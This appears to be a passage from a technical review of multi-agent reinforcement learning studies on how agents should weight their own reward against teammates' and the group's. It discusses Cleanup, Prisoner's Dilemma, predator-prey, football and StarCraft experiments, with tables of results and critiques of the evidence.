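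The preferences changed how agents behaved. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game and watched 100 episodes. Agents with higher preferred angles more often left the last apple in a patch, kept further away from other agents, and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to go and clean while there were still apples to pick. These agents had trained together in the same way, so differences in skill or training time are unlikely to explain the pattern. However, two populations are a small sample, and both were chosen for their success.

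### Sharing with a partner or with everyone

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, added a level between the individual and the whole group. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that add up to 1, and it learns from

$$R_i^{\text{credo}} = \psi\,r_i + \phi\,\bar r_{\text{team}} + \omega\,\bar r_{\text{all}}$$

where r_i is its own reward, r̄_team is the average over its team, and r̄_all is the average over every agent in the game. With φ = 0, this is the mixing formula from the first section, and ω is the mixing weight.

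The researchers put six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two that did not compete with each other. In each run, all six agents had the same credo. The researchers tested all 21 combinations of credo weights in steps of 0.2 and trained the agents eight times with each combination.

Five settings earned at least 30% more than full sharing among all six agents. One put a weight of 0.8 on the whole group's reward and 0.2 on the agent's own. The other four put most of the weight on the pair's reward, and one of these put all of it there. Agents that kept all of their own reward did worst.

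| Weight on own reward | Weight on the pair | Weight on all six | Average reward per agent | Usual division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners, 4 main pickers |

Under full sharing, too many agents cleaned. Radke and colleagues suggest that the cleaners had little incentive to learn to pick because they received a sixth of every apple that the two pickers collected. With a mixing weight of 0.8, an agent's share of each apple it picks doubles from 0.167 to 0.333, while its share of each apple another agent picks falls only from 0.167 to 0.133. Learning to pick therefore becomes much more rewarding, and cleaners still benefit from the apples that others pick.

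The better division of work probably didn't appear reliably. In the typical run the researchers describe, four pickers collected about 600 apples each, which would average 400 per agent across the whole team. The reported averages are about 300, so some runs, or some parts of the measured period, must have gone much worse.

The paper also reports that the best settings were highly equal, but it measures equality after rewards are shared. A cleaner that picks no apples counts as well off if it is trained on reward from its partner's apples, and full sharing scores a perfect 1 by definition. McKee and colleagues measured what each agent earned in the game, so the two sets of equality scores aren't comparable.

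Full sharing did best in a simpler game. Radke and colleagues had 25 agents, in five teams of five, play the Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly chosen pairs. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner b, which is larger than c. The group earns the most if everyone always cooperates. Agents with fully shared reward learned to do so, while agents with only individual reward learned never to cooperate. The drawback of full sharing in Cleanup may not have appeared here because the same action is right for every agent, so they don't have to divide up the work.

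More surprisingly, agents that shared only with their own team often cooperated with everyone. They could see which team a partner came from, and helping an outsider made their team lose c and gain nothing. Radke and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards from cooperating with teammates strengthened cooperation in general. Each agent also used the same neural network with partners from all five teams, so a habit learned with teammates may have carried over to outsiders. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) reports an earlier version with 30 agents and c = 1, in which teams of six cooperated with outsiders when the benefit was 5 but not when it was 2.

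### How large a group should share

The 2022 paper also divided six Cleanup agents into teams of different sizes. Teammates shared all their reward with each other and none with anyone else.

| Teams | Result | Usual division of work |
|---|---|---|
| One team of six | Lower reward than teams of two or three | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| Two teams of three | Highest reward, with high equality | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
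| Three teams of two | About the same reward, slightly less equality | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| Six separate agents | Very low reward | In one example, 1 cleaner and 5 free-riders |

With three teams of two, the best division of work needs only two cleaners, so one team can send both its members to the orchard and rely on the other two teams to clean. Free-riding had moved from individuals to teams, which lowered equality but not total reward, because a third cleaner wasn't needed.

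*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical reason why medium-sized teams might learn best. A lone agent gets no immediate reward for a job such as cleaning. An agent with teammates may receive a share of the reward for a teammate's apple while it is cleaning, and this is more likely in a larger team. But the larger the team, the less the average reward depends on what any one agent does.

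Suppose, for illustration, that each teammate has a 30% chance of picking an apple at any given moment.

| Team size | Chance that an agent receives some reward while it cleans | Share it gets of an apple it picks itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 25% |
| 8 | 92% | 12.5% |

In a team of eight, an agent almost always receives some reward while it cleans, but it would also receive some while standing still. So the agent can no longer learn much from the reward about whether cleaning was useful.

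The paper's proof shows that as a team grows very large, its average reward approaches a constant, which carries no information about anyone's actions. Rescaling the reward wouldn't help, because an agent's own effect shrinks faster than the noise, as with OpenAI Five's heroes. If n agents earn rewards that vary independently, the effect shrinks as 1/n but the noise only as 1/√n, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to n, much as Bagnell and Ng found.

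Radke and colleagues tested the theory in several games, and teams of two to four generally did best. The clearest test was a game with four locations. Visiting one location switches on a reward, visiting another collects it, and the other two are useless. A lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 67%. Larger teams visited the switch too often and the reward too rarely, and their estimates of how good each action was became more alike, as the theory predicts.

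The Cleanup results in the same paper are harder to interpret. The researchers added agents to the map as the team grew, so more agents competed for the same apples. The average reward per agent could therefore fall even if they all learned perfectly. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem because the number of agents stayed at six and only the sharing changed.

The researchers took less random actions as a sign of specialization, reasoning that an agent with a settled role acts more predictably. Actions were least random in Cleanup teams of two. Maps of where agents earned their rewards support this interpretation, which predictable behaviour alone would not establish. In a team of four, two agents cleaned different halves of the river while the others picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them kept to the same stretch of river.

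McKee and colleagues saw specialization as a failure to learn the whole game, whereas Radke and colleagues saw it as useful teamwork. The right view depends on how the agents will be used. A fixed group can rely on one agent to always clean, but an ad hoc team might end up with five agents that only clean and none that pick.

### Individual preferences about a shared task

In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) studied agents that share a task but prefer different ways of doing it, like musicians with different tastes in the same ensemble. Each agent's reward was again a weighted sum of team and individual reward, but agent k had its own mixing weight α_k, and its individual reward was for acting in its preferred way rather than for what it earned.

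The researchers worked out how high the weight must be for an agent to have no reason to abandon the team's best plan. Suppose that by deviating, the agent would gain g in individual reward and cost the team L in team reward. It will stick to the plan if

$$\alpha_k > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

For player A in the two-player football example, this again gives a threshold of 4/7. So weights below 1 can be enough, but this calculation gives no reason to expect them to work better than a weight of 1.

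Durugkar and colleagues trained four predators to surround one prey on a 10-by-10 grid, with a team reward of 1 for catching it within 100 steps and −1 for failing. They tested 23 combinations of individual preferences with many sets of mixing weights. Agents with some weight on their preferences did better than agents trained only on the team reward. An automatic search then looked for good weights. After 34 training runs, the best weights on the team reward were about 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, so all four predators learned mostly from their own preferences. They caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, less than half the time that the strongest comparison method took.

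In a second task, four agents each played one note at a time and had to form valid chords. The best weights for the four agents were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49. With these weights, they scored more than three times as much as agents that learned only from the team reward. The best mix therefore varied greatly between tasks and between agents in the same task.

These results are only weak evidence that selfishness helps. Three of the four predator preferences came from existing strategies that could already catch the prey, so rewarding an agent for following its preference also taught it how to catch it. The team reward arrived only at the end of an episode, so frequent guidance would help whether it was individual or shared. This doesn't explain why giving preferences some weight still worked better than giving them none when the preference was to move at random. Durugkar and colleagues say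 that when preferences help needs further study.

The scores of the best weights are probably also somewhat too high. The search tested each set of weights in a single training run, and the best of 34 runs is likely to have benefited from luck.

### Learning two policies instead of adding rewards

Adding individual and team rewards together requires a single policy to serve both. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from frequent individual rewards and chooses the agent's actions during training. The team policy learns from the rarer team reward, using the experience that the individual policy collects. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

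The method, called IRAT, also pulls the two policies towards each other. Leaving out the limits on how far each update can go, the policies learn to increase

$$J_{\text{own}}(\pi) - a\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{team}}(\hat\pi) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\hat\pi)$$

J is the expected total of each kind of reward, and KL measures the difference between policies, as in the football experiments. Early in training b is large, so the team policy imitates the individual one and picks up basic skills. Later b falls and a rises, so the individual policy moves towards the team policy and explores situations that matter to the team. The schedule resembles raising team spirit, except that the team policy's goal never includes individual reward.

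Wang and colleagues compared IRAT with simpler approaches, including individual reward alone, team reward alone, the sum of the two, and a switch from individual to team reward partway through training. Their hardest test was simulated half-pitch football, which, unlike Cleanup, has two opposing sides. Four learning players attacked against opponents that followed a fixed program. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and the individual rewards covered shots, passes, possession and staying onside.

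| Reward | Result over 50 million training steps |
|---|---|
| Individual only | Improved quickly, then scored fewer goals after about 15 million steps |
| Team only | Improved slowly, but finished level with IRAT |
| Sum of individual and team | Improved quickly, but finished below team reward alone |
| Individual for 20 million steps, then team | Same as individual only at first, then improved after the switch |
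| IRAT | Reached six goals a game within 5 million steps, and finished joint highest |

The other methods needed at least 20 million steps to reach six goals. This fits the idea behind annealing team spirit, that individual rewards help early but hinder learning later, and it fits OpenAI's short tests, in which heroes with no sharing led only at the beginning. But Wang and colleagues simply added the two rewards and did not report trying other weights. A sum with less individual reward might have finished higher, so their comparison doesn't show that full sharing is the best end point in general.

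Wang and colleagues also define individual reward slightly differently than OpenAI did for Dota 2. They count all shaped rewards as individual, so switching to team reward also removed every frequent reward. When OpenAI raised team spirit, heroes still received frequent rewards for gold and kills, but shared them.

The difference matters because a sudden switch can make agents forget what they have learned. In a simpler task, five predators had to catch two prey, and the team earned reward only when at least two predators hit the same prey. Predators that switched to team reward halfway through training gradually lost their skills and ended up performing about as badly as predators that had never had individual reward, which had learned almost nothing. But the players in the football test improved after the switch, presumably because they could already score often enough to keep learning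 from goals.

Two other tasks had individual rewards that conflicted with the team's goal. In one, three agents had to reach a landmark together, but the landmark was smaller than they were and each agent lost reward for collisions. Agents trained with IRAT learned to collide despite the penalty and earned much more team reward than those trained with the other methods.

None of the methods produced much passing in the football test. The players learned to dribble into the penalty area and shoot, which was enough to beat the programmed opponents. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how quickly players learned to score under different rewards, but it provides little evidence about coordination.

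### Learning the weights

Other researchers have tried to let agents learn how to divide reward, so that no one has to choose a weight. *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate reward function for each agent and adjusts it to increase the team's reward. Population-based training also adjusts each agent's rewards in Capture the Flag, but by copying successful agents instead of calculating how each reward should change.

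In *AIIR-MIX* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the mix can change at every step of a game. One network estimates each agent's contribution by comparing what the agents observe and do, and turns the estimate into an individual reward. A second network combines the individual and team rewards. Its weights are set by the team reward, so the way it combines them varies. In small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, Li and colleagues report a higher average win rate than LIIR and other established methods. Each network also improved results on its own.

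A related approach starts with nothing but the result of each game. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2026), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method called IMAP that compares pairs of finished games and learns a reward for every step, such that the more successful game in each pair tends to get the higher total. This estimated team reward is a weighted sum of individual parts:

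$$\hat R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\, r_{i,t}, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i = 1$$

IMAP learns the weight α_i, which is agent i's share of the estimated team reward, along with the individual parts r_{i,t}. α_i is not a mixing weight, because it doesn't set how much weight agent i gives to its teammates' rewards. In the main version, each agent learns from its own part, scaled by α_i, rather than from the whole sum.

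An agent that learns only from its own part of the reward can still neglect the team. Bui and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the individual parts push the agents, on average, in the same direction as the estimated team reward. This can fail over a longer game, because one agent's action may change what its teammates can earn later, as a pass does in football. The researchers prove a limit on the resulting error, but only relative to the estimated team reward, which may differ from the true goal.

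In tests where agents learned only from final results, this version had a higher average score than every other method tested in all nine scenarios of one set of StarCraft battles and in two of three scenarios of another. It also led in all four tasks in which several agents controlled parts of a simulated body. Dividing credit among individual agents can therefore work well even when the only true reward is given to the team as a whole.

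In two other papers from 2026, training sets separate weights for each agent on goals such as speed and safety. These weights don't balance individual and team reward, but they raise the same question of whether all teammates should have the same weights. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the team a fixed preference among the goals and adjusts each agent's own preference during training, according to how learning from that preference affects the team's result.

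*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small worked example in which different reward weights help only when each agent has the weights that suit its part in the task. Two agents each choose a number, and the team does best when the numbers are a certain distance apart and centred on zero. One guiding reward is higher for numbers near 1 and the other for numbers near −1. If both agents give the two rewards the same weights, the best result they can reach is −1.5625. With suitable separate weights they reach −1.5. If the agents swap those weights, the result falls to −1.75, although the weights are just as varied.
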